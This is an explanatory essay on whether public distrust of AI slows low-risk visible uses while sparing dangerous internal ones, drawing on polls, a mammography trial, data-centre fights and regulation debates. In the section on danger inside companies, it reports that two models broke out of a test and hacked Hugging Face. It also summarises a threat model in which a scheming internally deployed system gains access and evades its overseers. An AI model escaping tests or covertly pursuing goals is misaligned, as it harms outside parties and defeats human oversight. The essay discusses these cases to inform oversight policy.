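# Does Public Distrust of AI Slow the Wrong Uses?

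## The question and the terms it needs

Public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's unwillingness to accept some use of it, whether as users, patients, workers, neighbours or voters. *What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the surveys and concludes that people in the United States and Britain may be more worried than hopeful about the effects of AI, though results vary from poll to poll and many people are both. Such distrust has slowed other technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops. People disagree about whether it slows the parts of AI that matter. A common complaint is that people distrust the uses they can see, such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and hiring software, while the gravest dangers lie in uses they rarely see.

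A hypothetical hospital buys a system that reads scans and proposes diagnoses. Its patients insist on a doctor's opinion instead, so the hospital stops using it. These patients are warier than most. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reported a Gallup poll in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided a clinician could review and override them.

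Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI in its own research and engineering, where no member of the public has had an occasion to refuse it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In January the head of its coding tool had put the share at "pretty much 100%" (Nolan, 2026), but that was one employee's remark, while the 80% is a count. By August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

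### Uses people see and uses they do not

A *visible use* of AI is one that the people it affects meet directly and can recognise as AI, such as a driverless taxi. A *low-visibility use* is one that people outside the organisation running it seldom notice, such as a program that checks insurance claims for fraud.

The same field can include both visible and hidden uses of AI. Medicine usually appears on lists of visible uses, yet *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that only 16% of 3,488 US adults said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said no and 46% were not sure. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of responding physicians used AI at work, mostly for documents and summaries. The two figures measure different things, since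 a physician who uses AI to summarise a journal article has not used it on any particular patient. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many patients have had AI used in their care without knowing it.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on computers with little step-by-step direction. Given a bug report, a coding agent reads the program, edits it, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. *Enterprise automation* is AI doing work inside ordinary firms, out of customers' sight, as when a manufacturer has a model match invoices to orders overnight. It can run without agents, though firms increasingly use them. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a vendor's survey of over 500 technical leaders, found organisations using agents for work well beyond chat and single-step automation. The use of Claude also reflects the difference between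 the AI the public meets and the AI firms run. Anthropic found that just over half of conversations on Claude's chat website were collaborative, with a person learning something or working through a task. Automated use dominated the traffic through Claude's programming interface, which firms use to build the model into their own software.

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, that trains the most capable current AI models. *Internal deployment* is the use of an AI system only within the company that developed it, including before or without public release. The wording follows Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025). Their study for the research group Apollo Research, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argues that companies will use the most advanced systems they build internally before deploying them anywhere else. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic's charts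 list staff access separately from release.

*AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to do part of the work of designing, testing and training new AI systems. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

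Research automation and internal deployment overlap, but a developer can do either without the other. It can automate its research with a model that anyone can buy, or use an unreleased model just to draft emails.

### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

AI does everyday harm when it misreads a scan, turns down a qualified applicant or steers a car into a cyclist. These harms can be fatal, but they mostly affect one person or one group at a time, and courts, insurers and regulators have long experience with such cases.

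*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, collapse of critical systems or lasting loss of human control. Stix and colleagues describe one way such harm could arise. A company uses an AI system for AI research without realising that the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system gains access and resources through that work, and its overseers fail to detect what it is doing and lose control of it.

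A single use of AI can carry both kinds of danger. Suppose an electricity company gives an AI agent full access to its billing and switching systems. The agent might make an ordinary mistake, such as overcharging a pensioner, but a fault or an intruder could also cause it to cut off a region's power for weeks. Counting customer complaints would reveal the overcharging but give no warning of the blackout.

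The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls a system *high-risk* if its purpose is on a legal list that brings strict duties. The list includes software that ranks job applicants. Such software can treat people very unfairly, but nobody expects it to bring down a power grid, so a high-risk system in the Act's sense does not necessarily pose a catastrophic risk.

### What people say, what they do and what law does

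Arguments about distrust often treat a poll as evidence of what has slowed down, but polls measure attitudes, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Some weeks before the Gallup figure appeared, *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported that only one American in four was comfortable with a doctor using AI. That share is unlikely to have doubled in between. Gallup's respondents were judging AI that a clinician could overrule, which probably explains much of the difference. Pew Research Center polling also suggests that oversight matters. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found people generally open to AI in medical tasks but unwilling to have it work without human oversight. It also found that 47% expected AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors, while 10% expected an improvement. CBS News' *Americans wary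 of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* noted that in the same poll, more than half would accept supervised AI analysis of scans and lab results, but people did not want AI to lead the diagnosis. These polls could be cited to show either that Americans trust medical AI or that they do not.

People's attitudes do not translate directly into behaviour, as Dreksler and colleagues point out. A person can tell a pollster that AI has no place in medicine and still ask a chatbot about a rash. In a January 2026 survey of 1,007 people by Ohio State University's medical centre, reported by HealthDay, 25% said they were using AI to compare treatment options or to help make a treatment decision. Because respondents were describing their own behaviour, this is weaker evidence of what they did than a hospital's records would be.

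*Algorithm aversion*, which psychologists have studied in experiments, means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. An example is a patient who insists on a radiologist after learning that a program makes fewer mistakes. Public distrust of AI also includes sensible caution, such as insisting on a radiologist because nobody has tested the program.

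Law is also separate from public attitudes, because it binds people whatever they think and can lag far behind their views. In the survey by Yam and colleagues, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI used in their care, yet doctors' legal and ethical duties to get consent for it are still under discussion.

### How distrust can slow a technology

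Distrust can slow AI by four routes, and they do not reach the same uses.

The simplest is refusal. A passenger can order a taxi with a driver, a patient can ask for a human reading, and if enough people do so, the product fails. But people can refuse only if they know that AI is involved and have an alternative. In medicine, Yam and colleagues found that 53% of adults thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more. Customers can't refuse most enterprise automation because they don't know it is there. Internal deployment has no outside users who could refuse it, since the company keeps the system for its own staff. People could still boycott the company's public products, which would cost it money, but the company would decide what to cut.

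Organisations may hold back before anyone refuses, because they fear a lawsuit or a bad headline. An employer may drop a hiring tool that no applicant had heard of. This fear limits some uses that the public rarely sees, because liability depends on the result. A court can examine how an insurer came to deny a claim, whatever the claimant knew at the time. The fear does little where the harm has not happened yet, or would fall on people with no connection to the organisation that caused it. A frontier developer whose agents do its research has no injured customer to face in court, but its reputation can still suffer when insiders speak. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a dire warning about the technology, and ABC News traced much of the debate that followed to that resignation.

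Local opposition works on things that take up physical space. Residents can fight a data centre at a planning hearing, or press their city to keep driverless taxis off the streets. Hiring software and agents need no planning permission, so residents have no direct way to block them. People who object to a data centre's noise or its effect on their electricity bills may hold up the machines on which a frontier developer would train its next model, even if they have no view about frontier models. They also cannot easily target a use they dislike, since the same building can run a homework chatbot and an AI research agent.

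A company that loses in one county can also apply in the next. That would be *displacement*, which occurs when a blocked or disliked AI use reappears in a less visible form or place. The imaginary hospital could also cause displacement if it retired its diagnostic system, then sent its scans to a contractor who runs the same software in a back office.

Voters can obtain laws, which have the longest reach of the four, though only within the jurisdiction that passes them. A legislature can restrict systems that the public never encounters, or require reports on them, and Stix and colleagues interpret many existing and proposed laws as potentially covering internal deployment. But legislators can do little about a use they don't know about. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of AI research automation as almost wholly dependent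 on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs" and offers figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes.

Voters have to want such a law, and most have never encountered an internally deployed model. They may come to want one through *spillover*, which occurs when distrust formed through everyday AI causes support for rules on frontier developers. For example, a woman whom a hiring program rejected in seconds might, for that reason, back a candidate who promises safety tests for the largest models. This is spillover only if she would not have backed the candidate otherwise.

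### Three answers

The *mismatch claim* is that distrust slows uses with little catastrophic risk but not the most dangerous ones. For example, a city might ban driverless taxis while a developer's research agents run unhindered. Either half of the claim could be wrong. The slowed uses may matter more to catastrophic risk than they seem to, or distrust may slow the dangerous uses indirectly.

Those who accept the claim think public distrust of AI slows the wrong uses. In their view, it leads people to reject self-driving cars and AI diagnoses that could save lives, but does not slow the use of agents and internal systems that could cause a catastrophe.

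Others answer that slowing visible uses reduces serious risk. When people reject a product, AI companies have less money to build stronger models, and society has fewer systems that a failure or an attack could bring down.

Another reply is that everyday distrust leads to limits on frontier developers. People who are fed up with the AI they encounter become voters who want the industry regulated, and the resulting laws can cover systems those voters will never use.

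## The case that public distrust slows the wrong uses

The mismatch claim fits into a sentence, but it has several parts, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others. It needs all five of these premises:

1. Public distrust falls mainly on visible uses of AI. This would be false if people were just as unwilling to accept coding agents, or AI research inside companies, and acted on it.
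2. Distrust slows the uses it falls on. If people grumbled about a product but it spread as fast as it would have done anyway, they did not slow it.
3. Catastrophic risk lies mainly in low-visibility uses. Someone could refute this by showing that most plausible routes to catastrophe run through products anyone can use, such as a public chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen.
4. Slowing visible uses does not slow low-visibility ones. A frontier developer that lost customers and cut its research as a result would be evidence against this.
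5. The uses that distrust slows do more good than harm. Accident records and clinical trials could show the opposite.

Someone can think the rejected products are mostly bad and still believe that distrust does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. But if slowing driverless taxis and diagnostic software also slows frontier research, distrust may be useful even when people direct it at the wrong products.

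Few people who make this kind of argument hold all five premises. Most are writing about regulation and mention public distrust only as one possible cause of it.

Driverless cars are the usual example of a visible use that distrust has slowed. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, blamed fear for New York governor Kathy Hochul's reversal on driverless vehicles, which it considers much safer than human drivers. But it also noted that a drivers' group backed by Uber cheered the reversal, and that established businesses are often behind such opposition. If so, some of what looks like public distrust is lobbying by people protecting their income, and winning over the public might not end the delay.

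### Danger inside the companies

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, Helen Toner (2026), who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that policy has an enormous blind spot.

The White House had recently begun to expect frontier developers to safety-test their models before releasing them widely. Toner finds this sensible at first glance, since billions of people may end up using a model, but a developer's staff and agents use its newest models before release, and a test due on the release date can't prevent harm that happens earlier. One of the two models in the July hack was not yet cleared for release.

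Toner compares AI companies to chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where regulators oversee what happens inside as well as what comes out. The simplest remedy would be to run existing tests on the best models inside each company about once a quarter. Later, governments could place teams of examiners inside the companies' offices, as they do at major banks, and require the companies to report incidents.

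According to Toner, no current policy on frontier risk would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government, about the hack. This may not be quite true in Europe. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* concludes that the Act's definition of a serious incident probably would not cover the hack, because it damaged no physical property. But the European Commission has recognised that this definition fits frontier models poorly, and has addressed the problem in its guidelines for those models.

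Toner's article supports the premise that serious danger lies in uses the public rarely sees. It does not establish that most catastrophic risk lies there, since criminals could also do great harm with a released model. It also does not discuss public distrust. According to Toner, the White House turned to testing because AI had become better at helping human hackers, so the fixation on release dates did not come from patients or taxi passengers.

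### Rules that miss frontier risk

A law can regulate uses of AI, the models themselves, or the companies that build them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compared the three and concluded that laws on uses can be both burdensome and poorly targeted at frontier risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, banking, insurance or healthcare. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it determines who sees the ad. They expected some firms to avoid these requirements by not adopting AI at all.

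But the bill would have done little about a model that learns to deceive people. The model would probably learn this during training, and a firm that later used it to sort job applications could hardly detect the tendency, let alone remove it.

Laws on models have a different weakness, because a threshold based on training computation can miss capable models. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that line, though it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore place duties on companies, such as those spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law could cover a company's security and its internal use of models as well as its products.

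This supports much of the mismatch claim, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would not accept all of it. They expect laws on uses to burden model development too, because customers who face compliance costs adopt less AI. If they are right, slowing visible uses also slows frontier developers somewhat. They also accept that a law on uses could cover some internal deployment, such as a developer using its own model to trade on financial markets.

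*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an online post of four short stories, goes further and suggests that badly aimed rules could make a catastrophe more likely. In the first story, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company. She fears that its new model has dangerous abilities nobody has found. But the regulator will not approve the model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Her manager orders her to work only on that or lose her job.

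The post compares this with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, but it gives no figures on how safety teams spend their time. A rich company could hire someone else to deal with the tattoos. The story is more plausible if good safety researchers are so scarce that even a rich company can't quickly hire more.

Another of the stories fits poorly with the mismatch claim. After a hit film in which an AI kills everyone, a frightened United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers carry on in India, China and elsewhere, and within four years the world is back where it was, with less concern for safety. Here public fear directly affects frontier developers and still fails. The writer made some of the stories incompatible on purpose, so the post doesn't contradict itself, but anyone who uses it to defend the mismatch claim has to leave this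 story out.

Some opponents of badly aimed rules want no AI regulation, while others want different rules. Tabarrok (2024) took the first view in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. In the discussion that followed, Tabarrok argued that firms weigh future costs better than governments do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, replied that a world without regulation would be in even more danger. But Kokotajlo did not support every kind of regulation, and feared that the kind then under discussion would lead to a pause that spared the biggest companies. At a minimum, Kokotajlo wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, which is close to what Toner proposed two years later.

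### Data centres as a test

Opposition to data centres challenges the idea that distrust doesn't slow frontier development, because developers need data centres to train frontier models. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opponents have blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars.

Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but thinks most environmental complaints about data centres are mistaken, doubts that blocking the centres slows the dangerous part of AI development. Frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knows of none that local opponents have blocked. Many other data centres run finished models for customers. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while training continues, which Masley considers a bad trade for safety. Masley also cites an estimate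 by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked centres elsewhere.

Opponents can also win a vote and still fail to stop a project. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) describes how officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build it.

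Masley comes closer to holding the whole mismatch claim than Toner or Ball and Ramakrishnan do, though the argument is about data centres, not taxis or hospitals. Masley calls it speculative and says that a national moratorium on data centres, combined with export controls strict enough to stop China catching up, would most clearly prove it wrong.

Masley does not press a further worry. A developer with fewer customers could use its idle chips for research, and distrust would then speed up the work that Masley fears. But the developer would also have less money to buy its next batch of chips, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

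The history of nuclear power is also evidence against the idea that research continues regardless of public distrust. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes how American regulators tightened their rules until new nuclear plants became uneconomical. Although the rules applied only in the United States, they seem to have held back nuclear power research around the world, and countries that build plants today still use designs from before 1970. Power plants are highly visible, though, and AI may differ because a developer can use its models for its own research even if the public refuses to buy them, while a nuclear engineer can't use a reactor that nobody will build.

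### What people would lose

Other writers care mainly about the benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that regulation could slow life-saving inventions such as self-driving cars and healthcare tools, while advanced AI capabilities develop anyway. Cato's warning resembles the mismatch claim, but Cato calls the fears behind safety regulation speculative, so it has little reason to agree that low-visibility uses carry a serious risk of catastrophe.

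City Journal has argued that the economic gains from AI depend on how widely it spreads, and that public opinion will help decide this. Reason, a libertarian magazine, has warned that people may reject valuable uses, such as traffic control, along with some that it admits are problematic. A reader could accept both arguments without believing that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

In another article, City Journal asked whether it would be a moral harm not to develop AI that helps radiologists detect early cancers. There is good evidence on what such a system can do.

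*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

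*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening can also miss cancers that come to light before the next appointment or within two years of the last one, which doctors call interval cancers. When these are included in the total, radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening and those without it caught 73.8%, a statistically significant difference. AI did not increase false alarms, and 98.5% of the women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups.

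The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reported an absolute reduction of 0.21 per 1,000, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

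None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out. They also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Some of the additional cancers may be such cases.

The trial is strong evidence that one medical use of AI does more good than harm, but weaker evidence that distrust leads to deaths. Distrust may do little to slow a use like this, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and most Americans in the Gallup poll were comfortable with AI that a clinician could overrule. A woman at a screening clinic might also not notice that AI had sorted her mammogram.

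Public distrust might slow worse uses of AI. Sánchez also describes a hospital system for detecting sepsis that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patients who refused that system would have lost very little. In another study, after doctors had grown used to AI during colonoscopies, their rate of finding growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the decline.

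### An invented example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that visible and low-visibility uses each provide half of AI's benefits, but that visible uses carry only 5% of the catastrophic risk. Distrust slows the visible uses much more than the low-visibility ones.

| | Share of catastrophic risk | Share of benefit | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible uses | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| Low-visibility uses | 95% | 50% | 1% |

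Suppose also that risk and benefit are proportional to use, so that a 30% slowdown removes 30% of each. Slowing visible uses then removes 1.5% of the total risk (30% of 5%), and slowing the others removes 0.95% (1% of 95%), for a total of about 2.5%. The same calculation for benefit gives 15% plus 0.5%, or 15.5%.

The two percentages measure different things, so society does not necessarily lose six times as much as it gains. If AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, removing 2.5% of that risk would save about 20 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. Many people would give up 15.5% of AI's benefits for that.

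These are arguably the wrong uses to slow because slowing others would reduce risk far more for the same loss of benefit. If distrust slowed low-visibility uses by 30% and visible ones by 1%, the lost benefit would still be 15.5%, but the risk would fall by about 28.6%, more than eleven times as much.

This argument depends on risk being proportional to use, which may well be false. A single badly supervised system in one company might cause a catastrophe, in which case a little less use everywhere would barely help. Visible uses could also be more dangerous together than separately if hospitals, banks and power companies all came to rely on the same model.

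The example also treats a slowdown as a permanent cut. A company that starts using its research agents a year late may run the same risk a year later, unless someone makes them safer in the meantime. But a year's delay in better cancer screening does lasting harm to any woman whose cancer the screening would have caught in time.

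## The case that slowing visible uses reduces serious risk

A trained model harms nobody until somebody lets it do something, such as approve loans or open valves at a waterworks. If the danger lies in what people allow AI to do, then patients and job applicants who object to its use in high-stakes decisions are opposing a source of that danger.

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. New methods, such as large language models, come first. Companies then turn them into products, people and firms decide whether to use them, and eventually workplaces and laws adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benefits and risks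 both arise mainly in the later stages, so they want most regulation to focus there.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Training it to refuse such requests would block honest marketers too, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters and safer browsers. They would control AI agents in a similar way, by giving each one access only to what its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and making its actions reversible.

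Both want AI to spread, and they take seriously the worry that rules on high-risk uses are already too burdensome. Neither defends public distrust. Their essay supports the case for distrust only if distrust, like good caution, slows dangerous and unproven uses the most.

### Time to learn

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting whether they will, for example, commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for the lag in adopting newer methods, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave outside tests.

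The hospital software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what a doctor had already noticed. Hospitals that waited for outside tests could learn of these faults before using the tool.

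Institutions can also learn from accidents while they are still small. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop, and regulators could revoke a company's licence along the way. Cruise, which put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor believe Waymo's caution helped it win, but they compare only four companies, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company, Alphabet.

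Social media is their example of a technology whose regulators did not learn in time. Investigators can usually tell which car caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected society. Extra time helps most when people can work out what went wrong.

Slowing visible uses also helps only if somebody is still using the technology. If New York keeps driverless taxis off its streets, its regulators can learn only from other cities. A hospital may learn a lot if distrust limits it to a small, supervised trial, but it learns nothing if distrust prevents the trial.

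### What AI progress has overtaken

The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. That description was out of date within a year. In *November Inflection*, Fowler dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents could suddenly handle much harder problems. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's own merged code.

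The essay's prediction about jobs has done better. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that AI speeds up the middle of the work but not deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job to begin with. Narayanan also reported in the talk that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about 24 months, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gets the same task right every time and whether people can undo its mistakes, both of which matter to a hospital.

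Their view of AI research automation has also shifted. In September 2025, they wrote in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab, though with less dramatic effects than many expect. Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude was leading a month later.

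There is also evidence that agents still struggle with less structured research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data and stopped with more than half of their budget for paid AI services unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written work. The result is also weak evidence about research with a clear score, such as making a model run faster, which agents already do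 well.

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. If a robot stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, the stage at which such behaviour was supposed to be found safely. Controls on how hospitals and employers use AI would not have stopped the attack. Better security at OpenAI or Hugging Face might have, which fits the essay's advice to strengthen the likely targets.

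### Harms that matter in themselves

Distrust of visible uses does some good if it prevents enough unfair rejections and missed cancers, even if the chance of catastrophe stays the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that if AI is normal technology, large social harms such as entrenched discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic ones. People and organisations already pursue their own interests at others' expense, and AI would help them do more of it. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a *speculative* risk that an advanced AI will do enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions (catastrophic misalignment).

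Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because observation is unlikely to settle whether there will be one. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as speculative. But research might also show that the risk is real, and we might not have the seven years' notice that the astronomers had.

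Some people think that everyday harms could add up to a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from a gradual build-up of damage to political and economic institutions. If the gradual route is likely, the mismatch claim understates how much of the catastrophic risk comes from visible uses. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about slow damage but doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence.

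They also oppose drastic laws aimed at superintelligence. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that this argument does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. But distrust of a whole field can be a clumsy response to those harms. An insurer might use one program to reject claims and another to turn scanned forms into text, and a customer who objects to "AI in insurance" objects to both.

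### Customers' money

The previous example assumed that a 30% fall in visible uses would barely affect low-visibility ones. The effect could be much larger if lost sales forced frontier developers to cut their research.

Developers seem to need people to use their products. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the company had focused more on making the model easy to use than on a leap in ability. OpenAI was also sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. A company that could fund itself with investors' money indefinitely would have less reason to do either.

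How much research falls depends on the share of the company's revenue that comes from visible uses. If they supply half, a 30% fall in those uses costs the company 15% of its revenue. If investors replace a third of the lost money and the company cuts research in proportion to the rest, research falls by 10%. If visible uses supply only a tenth of revenue, research falls by 2% under the same assumptions.

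Applying those cuts to all low-visibility uses, and keeping the other invented numbers, gives the following results:

| Effect of a 30% fall in visible uses | Cut in low-visibility uses | Catastrophic risk removed | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| Visible uses supply a tenth of revenue | 2% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Visible uses supply half of revenue | 10% | 11% | 20% |

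In the last row, low-visibility uses account for 9.5 points of the 11% reduction in risk (10% of 95%), and visible uses for the other 1.5. Distrust removes more than four times as much risk here as in the original example, but it still loses more benefit than necessary. Slowing every use by 11% would remove the same risk and lose only 11% of the benefit.

The uses that people reject may also bring little income to the companies that train frontier models. Epic's sepsis tool came from a hospital software company, and most of the decision software on Narayanan and Kapoor's list used old statistical methods. Refusing such products costs a frontier company little or nothing, whereas refusing a chatbot subscription directly reduces its revenue. Distrust may have the least effect on income from coding agents, since the buyers are programmers and their employers, and the public rarely knows which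 program wrote an app.

Investors can fund research years before a product makes money, and a developer that loses one kind of customer may persuade them that another will replace it. But investors expect their money back eventually, so if they came to believe that the public would never accept AI in medicine or transport, they might cut their funding by much more than the developer had already lost in sales. A rich parent company can be more patient because it can fund the research with profits from its other businesses.

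### Rules that governments can enforce

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, makes a more practical case for concentrating on uses. He argues that governments can regulate how people apply AI within their own countries but have little power over how fast AI advances worldwide. Koonin (2026) gives three reasons in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper.

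Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Making a nuclear weapon requires large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in seconds, and a rented computer cluster training a model looks much like one forecasting the weather from outside.

Countries also have strong reasons to cheat on AI agreements. Koonin compares AI with greenhouse gases, where governments repeatedly promised more than they delivered, and expects AI agreements to do worse because a country that complied could fall behind militarily as well as economically. The third reason is that too many people benefit from AI's improvement. Cancer doctors, farmers and teachers would all lose something if it stopped, so Koonin doubts that any government could hold AI back for long.

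The argument about verification is weaker for the most capable models than for small ones. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Frontier training needs far more equipment, and by Masley's estimate it happens on only about a dozen campuses, which are much easier to find than a rented cluster. Inspectors would still struggle to tell from outside what the machines were doing, and a foreign government might not let them in.

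Koonin observes that resistance to AI in the United States is overwhelmingly about its use and energy demand, and only rarely about whether the country should stay at the frontier. A defender of distrust could say that the public is therefore objecting to the things that law can regulate. But an easily enforced rule can still do little about catastrophic risk, and Koonin does not claim that rules on hiring or policing would reduce it. Koonin wants the United States to keep its lead, and would also require frontier developers to record their models' abilities, test results and incidents for a government body to inspect. Distrust of visible uses tends not to reach these developers.

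### Capability that builds up unused

Delaying the adoption of AI does not delay improvements in its capabilities. If a hospital refuses AI for five years, the model it finally accepts will have had five more years of improvement, and its staff will have had no practice with the weaker versions. Meanwhile, less cautious people can use the new abilities as soon as they are available.

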